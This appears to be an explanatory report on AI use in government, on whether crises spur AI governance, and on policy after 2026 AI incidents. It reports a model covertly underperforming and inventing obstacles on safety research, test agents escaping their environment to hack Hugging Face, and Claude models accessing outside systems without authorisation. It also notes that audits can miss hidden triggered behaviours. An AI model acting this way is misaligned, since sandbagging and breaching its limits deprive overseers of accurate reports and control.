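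Most other uses are more modest. A US government inventory from 2023 listed over 1,000 uses of AI, and Bullock and colleagues found that most processed information or supported human decisions. None was an agent that completed varied, complex tasks by itself. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, a 2026 review published with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, examined 50 uses of AI in public participation across 22 countries. These uses included translating, transcribing and moderating discussions, and sorting large numbers of comments.

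Fifty selected cases can show what governments are trying, but not how often it works. The OECD also points out that public participation often has little connection to later decisions, partly because politicians lack the will to use it, and better transcription won't fix that. The OECD lists inaction among the risks, alongside exclusion and loss of public trust, so it shares the worry about governments that fall behind.

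### How reliable is the advice?

Chatbots still make mistakes on questions with published answers. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical voting questions. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14% of October's answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

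If 14% of an AI's answers are wrong, a voter who asks it five unrelated questions will get at least one wrong answer more than half the time. The voter could check those answers with an election office, but a minister who asks how a new safety rule would affect AI research has no official answer to check against.

A capable system may also do worse work than it could. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of graded items when OpenAI described the work as research into AI capabilities, and about 10% when OpenAI described it as safety research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as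 teaching models to evade monitoring. But the model didn't refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance.

This result covers one model on one kind of task, and an earlier OpenAI model showed almost no gap. A government would still be unwise to assume that good work on tax forms guarantees good work on AI regulation. Officials could copy OpenAI's method by submitting the same bill several times under different parties' names and comparing the quality of the advice. They would need roughly 500 graded items under each label to have a four in five chance of detecting a gap as large as OpenAI's.

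### One model, many offices

Government offices that use the same model tend to make the same mistakes, because copies of a model share the same training. Suppose a minister consults three advisers who are each wrong 5% of the time and follows the majority. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If all three rely on one model and make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time, although their agreement makes the advice look much safer.

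Australia's Robodebt scheme showed that one software error can harm many people, even without modern AI. From 2015, software spread people's annual income evenly over the year and compared it with their welfare payments, so anyone with irregular work could appear to have been overpaid. The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A careless official would have harmed far fewer, and colleagues in other offices might have noticed that the official's decisions differed from their own.

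### Persuasion and false crowds

AI can also influence the voters who are supposed to correct a government that relies on bad advice. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues asked voters to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier research had found for political advertisements. These voters had agreed to take part in a study, but a real campaign would first have to persuade people to talk to its chatbot.

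Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, expects AI to make citizens' initiatives much cheaper, since it can draft the law, find likely supporters and write a different appeal to each of them. Altman regards such initiatives as a safety valve that lets people act when parties ignore them. To show how this could go wrong, Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where AI-generated personas posing as neighbours and retired soldiers flood online forums, and 58% of voters approve mass deportations. Cheaper drafting would also help groups that can't afford lawyers. But initiatives usually require thousands of signatures partly to show that many people care, and signatures become weaker evidence of this as they become easier to collect.

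Public consultations are even easier to flood, because anyone can send a comment. In 2017 the American telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one 19-year-old student. Many were easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but AI could word each one differently.

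Identity checks would remove fake participants, but they wouldn't stop real people from letting AI write for them. Choosing participants by lot is a better defence, because a campaign can't add members to an assembly by sending more messages. It can still try to persuade the members once it knows who they are.

### What the safeguards leave uncovered

Buying AI from several suppliers makes it harder for one company to control a government, and Davidson and his co-authors recommend it for armed forces in particular. It protects less well against mistakes that the models share. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Using several suppliers also doesn't restrain a president who has authority over all of them.

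Open audits let outsiders look for bias and hidden loyalties. They work well for a short program with published rules, such as the one behind Community Notes. A large model is much harder to inspect, and an auditor who doesn't know the phrase or date that triggers a hidden behaviour may never see it. A supplier can also change the model's instructions after the audit. Governments will resist any open audit of military systems, even though those are the most useful systems for a coup.

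Human sign-off keeps someone responsible for each decision, but it can become a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that over two months, doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Smaller caseloads would help, but they would use up much of the time that AI was supposed to save. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits on automation to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries gain more by evading them as automation becomes more valuable.

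Human sign-off would fail more completely if AI became far more capable than the people checking it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that courts, legislators and regulators would then stop being separate checks, because each must understand the system well enough to judge what it is doing. Better design might keep such a system's powers narrow or help institutions survive its failures, but Rost doubts that design alone could make its reasoning understandable to citizens or stop them from being permanently at its mercy.

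A right of appeal helps people who know that a decision has harmed them. In 2017 an Australian tribunal member ruled several times that Robodebt claims had no legal basis. The government didn't challenge the rulings, which were not public, and continued the scheme for more than two years. If 10,000 people receive the same wrong decision and one in twenty appeals, correcting only the appealed cases leaves 9,500 errors. Publishing the rulings and rechecking every similar case would correct most of them. Neither step would help when AI advice leads a government to overlook a distant danger, because nobody has an individual decision to appeal until the harm arrives.

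## Is a crisis needed to force action?

Many people who worry about long-run risks expect governments to act only after something has gone visibly wrong. Some put their hopes in a warning shot, a survivable incident that shows a larger danger of the same kind is real. But "we need a crisis" can mean that a crisis is necessary (governments will not act without one), sufficient (they will reliably act after one), only helpful (it makes action more likely), or welcome (people who want action should hope for one).

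Evidence for one of these claims can have very little bearing on the others. For example, a kitchen fire makes a family more likely to buy a smoke alarm, but many families buy one without having a fire, some don't buy one even after a fire, and nobody should hope for a fire.

### How a crisis opens a window

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon explained sudden policy changes by describing three "streams" that usually flow separately. In the first, people argue about which conditions count as problems. In the second, experts and officials develop solutions, often for years before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, including elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when a recognised problem, a workable solution and a favourable mood coincide. It soon closes, so campaigners who start drafting a plan only once it opens may be too late.

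A disaster can open a policy window. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studies "focusing events", sudden harms that move an issue up the political agenda. By his definition, as given in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. Officials therefore can't deal with it quietly first. Slow harms such as a warming climate rarely meet this condition.

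*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents, and found that most such "focusing events" changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. But people then argue about what the event means. After an oil spill, environmental groups may demand an end to offshore drilling, while the company blames one careless captain. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* also warns that the effects of these events vary over time and between fields.

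Crises can also weaken vetoes. In normal times, a minister, a legislature or an industry can block a proposal with little risk. During an emergency, power tends to shift to a few officials, and anyone who delays them may be blamed for further deaths or bank failures.

### The deadlock over AI

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only after a crisis. They attribute the deadlock to national interests rather than a lack of foresight. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it sees little reason to accept limits in a treaty. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Smaller powers want access to the technology and fear that strict rules would cost them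 investment.

Regulators also have far less money than the companies. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest data-centre companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, whereas the EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. Governments can't agree on how dangerous AI is, partly because the companies hold most of the evidence. On this view, a better summit would not help, but a disaster might make inaction worse for governments than agreement.

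The financial crisis of 2007–08 led governments to act together. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, so each government had its own reason to cooperate. Officials understood how a panic spreads, and central banks already had the power to lend. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III rules, which made banks hold more capital. Regulators now score large banks on their importance to the financial system, and any bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision. However, poorer countries that had suffered from the crisis had little say in the new rules.

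The WannaCry attack of May 2017 had a smaller effect. The malicious software locked files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. The attack did help to establish that hospitals should be off limits, though UN experts had begun work on such norms by 2015. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, so it was avoidable.

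Wilkinson and colleagues use COVID-19 as their example of failure. Its scale and urgency should have produced cooperation, but governments disputed its origin, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers similarly, people trust the relevant experts, and an institution is ready to act.

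The Chernobyl disaster is a good example of a crisis forcing action. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects, so negotiators had a starting point.

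The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows that a near miss can be enough to force action. American and Soviet leaders waited hours for each other's messages while their forces prepared for war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, and that August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958, so the plan for the treaty was also partly ready before the crisis.

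These cases are good evidence that crises can help, but not that crises are necessary, because the cases were all selected for having had one. Testing whether crises are necessary requires looking at agreements that governments and scientists reached without a disaster.

### Agreements without a disaster

| Agreement | What prompted it | What the parties gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Rival territorial claims and a successful year of joint research | Military bases and weapons tests on the continent |
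| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Fear of an arms race in orbit | Nuclear weapons in orbit and bases on the Moon |
| Asilomar guidelines (1975) | Scientists' worries about their own work | Some genetic experiments, until they were safer |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Evidence that industrial chemicals destroy ozone | Half the production of the main chemicals by 1999 |

The Antarctic Treaty is impressive because the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in the middle of the Cold War, and it lets each side inspect the other's stations at any time. In 1952, an Argentine party had fired machine-gun warning shots over the heads of British researchers, but nobody was hurt, and the incident came seven years before the treaty.

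The Outer Space Treaty is a less clear case. An American nuclear test in space had damaged several satellites in 1962, and the Cuban missile crisis came a few months later. Still, nobody had put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Ground-based missiles could already reach their targets, so the United States and the Soviet Union were giving up something they did not need.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. No accident had happened, but some leading researchers had called for a voluntary pause the year before because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. The meeting recommended stronger containment for riskier experiments, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976, which it relaxed as the work proved safer than people had feared. Asilomar is a good example of both foresight and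 correction. But relatively few laboratories could do the research, most depended on public money, and waiting a few months did not threaten anyone's national security.

The Montreal Protocol required a bigger sacrifice, because the chemicals it restricted were profitable and widely used in refrigerators and spray cans. If it counts as an agreement reached without a crisis, it is the strongest evidence that governments can act early even when acting is expensive.

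### Was the ozone hole a crisis?

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In March 1985, governments signed a convention that promised cooperation and research but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

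The order of events suggests that the ozone hole helped, since governments set binding limits only after its discovery. It was also easy to understand and to show on a map. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that it had little influence on the terms of the Montreal Protocol, because scientists had no conclusive evidence of its cause until after the signing. In 1990 governments went further and agreed to stop making CFCs by 2000.

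The ozone hole served as a warning shot by making a larger danger believable, but it was not a disaster. People learned of it from instruments, not from mass deaths. It therefore supports the claim that a visible signal helps, but not that people have to suffer first.

A crisis is therefore not strictly necessary, but one may still be needed before governments limit AI. In most of these cases, governments gave up little by showing restraint, and a cheat could not have gained a decisive advantage before the others responded. Governments that see AI as the key to military power believe that they would give up a lot and that a cheat might gain a decisive advantage. None of these agreements shows that governments will accept limits under those conditions without a shock.

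### Disasters that changed too little

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 should have been enough to force action if any disaster was, but countries failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons. In June 1946, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, with no country able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it distrusted an authority in which the United States would have more allies. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan, which went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

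After the bombing, both governments knew how terrible the weapon was, so they didn't need foresight to see the danger. Commitment was still a problem because neither side would make itself vulnerable first. The bombing may even have made agreement harder by showing what a country without the bomb could suffer.

The world's response to COVID-19 has been slow in a different way. Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began. But they can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them, and negotiators asked for more time in May 2026 (WHO, 2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

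The dispute is mainly over the terms for sharing viruses and vaccines. Countries that find a dangerous virus would share it quickly, and in return they want a fair share of the resulting vaccines. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

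Governments have made some progress. In 2024 they amended the existing international health rules in less than half the time the new agreement has taken so far. But the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a draft statement by world leaders, still described the world as "insufficiently prepared" for a pandemic.

### Soares and the failed practice run

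The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks the response to COVID-19 should greatly reduce people's hopes that a warning shot from AI would prompt governments to act. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) describes telling colleagues in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. A pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and a natural next step was to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or deadly. Governments fund much of this research, and few companies would lose money from a ban. Soares reasoned that if campaigners couldn't get a ban even then, they wouldn't get governments to coordinate on AI, where the commercial pressure to continue is enormous and the danger is harder to explain. By October 2022, in Soares's view, the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

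Soares considers two replies. One is that AI might require only modest help from governments, which Soares finds hard to understand. The other is that the advisers who took pandemic risk seriously were young and little known, and would have more influence in twenty years. Soares has some sympathy for this but doubts that good advisers make much difference.

Commenters on the essay made a stronger case against it. One listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including the "millennium bug", dangerous asteroids and the nuclear weapons left when the Soviet Union collapsed. Another had worked on British policy during the pandemic and found it surprisingly easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

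The argument also looks somewhat weaker now than it did in 2022. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with poor oversight, and to suspend it at home until new rules were ready. This was not a global ban, but it did restrict funding. A warning shot may still have an effect after most people have stopped expecting one, though a delay of years would be a problem if the technology is advancing by the month.

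COVID-19 is only one case, and it lacked most of the conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues consider favourable. It shows that even an enormous crisis isn't sufficient to force action, but it doesn't show that a clearer crisis would also fail. The AI incidents of 2026 are a more direct test.

### Disasters that made policy worse

A shock can also speed up a race between rivals. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, most Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, the launch made clear why this mattered, and the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled by 1959. That was good for science, but the launch also fed fears of a "missile gap". The United States built more missiles to close the gap, which did not exist. A frightening display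 by an AI system could similarly persuade a government that it must build a better one before its rival does.

Emergencies are also useful to people who want power. The day after a fire at the German parliament in February 1933, Hitler's government issued a decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press. It remained in force until 1945. Democracies have also restricted rights in emergencies. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the United States imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. Congress apologised in 1988. The Patriot Act's surveillance powers are a milder example.

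Even a well-meant response can focus on the wrong danger. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Germany immediately shut eight reactors and scheduled the rest for closure. Coal power replaced much of the lost electricity. In 2019, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Those deaths drew less news coverage than a nuclear accident would have. An AI disaster could likewise lead governments to impose strict rules on chatbots, for example, while ignoring more dangerous systems that the public never sees.

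### A catastrophe with a known threshold

Better knowledge of a risk might prompt some of the action that would otherwise take a crisis. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany. Students played in groups of ten, and each could buy poker chips to help prevent a catastrophe, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, the catastrophe occurred and every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

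In one version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, or 15 each. If everybody else bought 15, a player who held back five expensive ones would save €5 but lose €15.25, so it made no sense to cheat. In another version, a computerised wheel set the threshold at the end, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Once the group had 100 chips, each extra one cut the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. Including the usual €0.05, an expensive chip was worth €2 to the whole group but only €0.20 to its buyer, who paid €1 for it.

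| What the players didn't know | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Players cooperated far less when they did not know the threshold for catastrophe, but uncertainty about its severity did no harm. When they knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. Players also proposed higher targets when the threshold was uncertain and then did much less to meet them, a pattern similar to that of many climate summits.

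Cooperation returns only when uncertainty about the threshold is very small. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculates that the range of possible thresholds in this game must be no more than about 16 chips wide. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth €0.75, less than it costs. The experimental results closely matched the theory. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups eliminated the risk, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed.

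In these games the players knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was, whereas real scientists might discover more as the danger approaches. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds. At first the players knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $108 and $132. Those groups then gave significantly more, and their average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 61%, compared with 42% for groups that received no warning and 90% for groups that knew the threshold all along. With only ten groups of each kind, the gap between 61% and 42% could be due to chance. A vaguer warning, that the threshold was between $84 and $156, made no clear difference.

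### What knowledge can and can't replace

The millennium bug suggests that this result applies outside the laboratory. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits and might have failed when 1999 became 2000. Everyone knew the date of the threshold, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs without waiting for a disaster. Few serious failures followed. It helped that each organisation was mainly protecting its own computers, so it had little to gain from leaving the work to others.

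Powerful AI has no such date. Researchers may agree that some future system could escape human control, but not on how capable it would have to be. Tests of AI models could narrow the range of estimates, though probably not by as much as cooperation required in these experiments. An accident might not narrow it much either, because it would show only that one system could cause one kind of harm. That is like learning how much the players stand to lose, and they cooperated without knowing that.

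Binding decisions can make up for some of the uncertainty, as they did in Balmford and colleagues' voting experiment, where the limit of a shared pool was unclear. But the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's study could break their pledges, as rival states can.

A treaty can itself penalise states that don't cooperate. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold for catastrophe is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement". When the threshold is uncertain, people have to enforce the agreement. The Montreal Protocol did this with trade restrictions, which made joining better than staying out once enough other countries had joined. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite a treaty that reduced oil pollution by setting tanker standards. Those standards became more valuable to each country as more countries adopted them. The treaty followed a major oil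 spill, so a crisis and clever design can work together.

### When the first disaster is the last

Waiting for a crisis to force action can't work if the first crisis is fatal, as it could be with what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A government that has survived every previous danger may wrongly conclude that it always will.

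Even if a smaller disaster is likely to come first, several things have to go right before it helps. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a survivable AI disaster before a fatal one, a 50% chance that people recognise what it means, and a 40% chance that governments then respond well enough. Waiting for a crisis would have a 14% chance of working. These numbers are invented, but they show that the overall chance can be low even when each guess is fairly hopeful.

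Whether AI will give any warning is disputed. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, early arguments about AI safety often relied on the assumption that it would not, and that things would go quickly from seeming fine to being beyond recovery. The essay calls this less plausible now, partly because AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others. A system good at deception but bad at planning might well get caught, while one good at both might not reveal itself until nobody could stop it.

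Warnings can also be hard to recognise. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical AI system that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. In a comment on the essay, a reader quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact". If an incompetent AI threatens someone but fails to do any harm, the threat looks funny, and engineers patch it as a minor bug.

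People have sometimes relied on calculation alone to deal with a possible disaster that would have left no chance to learn from it. During the Second World War, scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They worked out that it could not, and then tested the bomb. They could calculate the answer because the physics was well understood, whereas advanced AI is not. The answer also allowed them to continue, so the episode doesn't show that they would have stopped if they had found a danger.

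The search for asteroids is another encouraging case. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave marks about as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across, and it later succeeded. The collision had made the danger easy to imagine without hurting anyone. But the search was cheap and no country lost an advantage by taking part, so it was much easier than slowing an AI race.

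### Preparing before the window opens

Crises can prompt action but often don't, so it helps to be ready for one. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, with the main duties settled and separate parts that governments can match to the crisis. They cite the 2016 Kigali agreement to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate and had replaced chemicals that destroy ozone. A draft had existed for years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. No disaster occurred in the meantime, so the example supports preparation but weakens the claim that governments need a crisis to act.

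Their other proposals include emergency powers that start automatically when a stated condition is met, ways to shut down AI systems quickly, and private channels between governments. They also want government AI institutes to have a formal role in an emergency, and joint investigations so that countries can agree on what happened. An agreed trigger could prevent a long argument about whether an event is serious enough to justify emergency powers, but people could still dispute whether the event had occurred, especially if one company or government held the evidence. Courts and legislatures would need to be able to end the emergency powers, because preparing them in advance would also make them quicker to abuse.

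A draft can also obscure disagreements. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest leaving difficult questions about enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until governments are ready to approve the text. That may be the only way to produce a draft. But disagreements about enforcement contributed to the failure of the Baruch Plan, and the pandemic agreement is stalled because governments adopted the main text before deciding how to share pathogens and vaccines. If negotiators postpone the hardest question, the opportunity for agreement may pass before they resolve it.

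Preparation is still worthwhile, because it costs little compared with a disaster and can be useful without one. A new president, a trade deal or a sudden improvement in relations with a rival could also create an opportunity to act. Commenters on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* suggest hoping for such "windows of opportunity" instead of warning shots. The essay itself argues that campaigners need to explain the danger now in any case, since people will recognise a warning only if they already understand what it would mean.

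### Hoping for a small disaster

Someone could defend hoping for a warning shot on the grounds that it might save more lives than it took. Suppose an AI disaster killed 1,000 people but reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save about 80,000 lives on average, without counting future generations.

The weak point is the assumption that the disaster would reduce the risk. If it were just as likely to increase the risk by the same amount, perhaps by starting an arms race as Sputnik did, 1,000 people would die for no expected benefit. The historical record doesn't give good reason to be confident about whether a disaster would raise or lower the risk. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* also calls the hope for such a disaster callous, and says it distracts people whose purpose is to prevent disasters.

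Hoping for a disaster is different from expecting one, which may be realistic. Allowing one is much worse. An engineer who left a dangerous flaw in place to teach the public a lesson would be responsible for the victims. If the truth came out, people would also have good reason to distrust every later warning.

People can learn much of what they would learn from a disaster by studying near misses, provided they share them. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a ridge near Washington after its pilots misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which crews from every airline could report such incidents. The system was created only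 after a crash, but pilots have since been able to use it to learn from mistakes that killed nobody. AI companies could share their near misses in the same way, though each would have to report failures that it would rather keep from its rivals and customers.

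## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses the phrase "warning shot". The months that followed are therefore a test of how governments respond to a warning about powerful AI when no disaster has occurred.

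The facts came out in stages. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its involvement on 21 July. It published a technical report on 26 August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. Some details remained undisclosed even then, according to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

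In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. Other companies had similar problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models accessing outside systems without authorisation, and that Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

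### What followed, and who could enforce it

The table counts days from OpenAI's admission on 21 July.

| Day | Step | Does it bind anyone? | Who checks? | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | EU can fine developers of general-purpose models (2 August) | Yes | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| 50 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (9 September) | Partly: auditors must register, but companies need not hire one | State agencies | Unregistered auditors can't check compliance with state law |
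| 53 | Amodei's call to pace AI (12 September) | Only Anthropic, by its own promise | Outside evaluators | Damage to its reputation |
| About 65 | US–China dialogue and incident channel (late September) | A political promise | Nobody named | None stated |
| 70 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September) | "Morally", according to Trump | Company staff, outside auditors and board members | None stated |
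| Over 100 | Trump and Xi's statement in Shenzhen (November) | A political promise | Nobody named | None stated |
| 132 | Anthropic's training delay and waiting period (30 November) | No, Anthropic calls them experiments | Mainly Anthropic | Damage to its reputation |

The two steps with legal force were under way before July. In 2024 the EU had set the date for its fines, and California's legislators had been working on SB 813 since 2025. Six days after OpenAI's admission, the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems took effect, which temporarily weakened European law in that area.

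Amodei gave two reasons for the September call: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. The other companies gave up little by agreeing, because only Anthropic had promised to do anything. By the end of November, Anthropic had started working with evaluators inside the company.

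Twelve days after the essay appeared, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the White House, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an "incident". This could matter if, for example, agents built by an American company broke into a Chinese one, because Washington could call it a crime for the police to investigate while Beijing called it an attack. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts only for incidents that threaten national security.

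The White House also limited the dialogue's scope. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two sides planned their next exchange for November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, but their promise of human control over military AI included nothing that inspectors could check.

### The White House Accord

Five days after Xi's visit to the White House, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control over their most powerful models.

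1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These include measures to stop models from hacking systems they were not meant to access.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

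The first layer reflects the summer's incidents, and the third resembles what Amodei had asked for. But no layer gives a government agency any role, and the accord creates no new legal duties, though the signatories accept that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared the document to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump also signed an executive order that day. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

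The accord also provides little of the assurance that a stag hunt requires, because auditors report to the board of the company they audit. If OpenAI's auditor found a serious problem, OpenAI's directors would hear about it, but Anthropic and Google might not. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set common standards, and they could choose to share audit results at those meetings.

### The fight over a federal law

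Congress already had a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had circulated as a draft in June and introduced in July. It would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risks and set requirements for the evaluators. In return, it would override state laws written for the most advanced AI, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

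On 16 October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer and users, but the draft did not mention the harm that might come from not blocking it.

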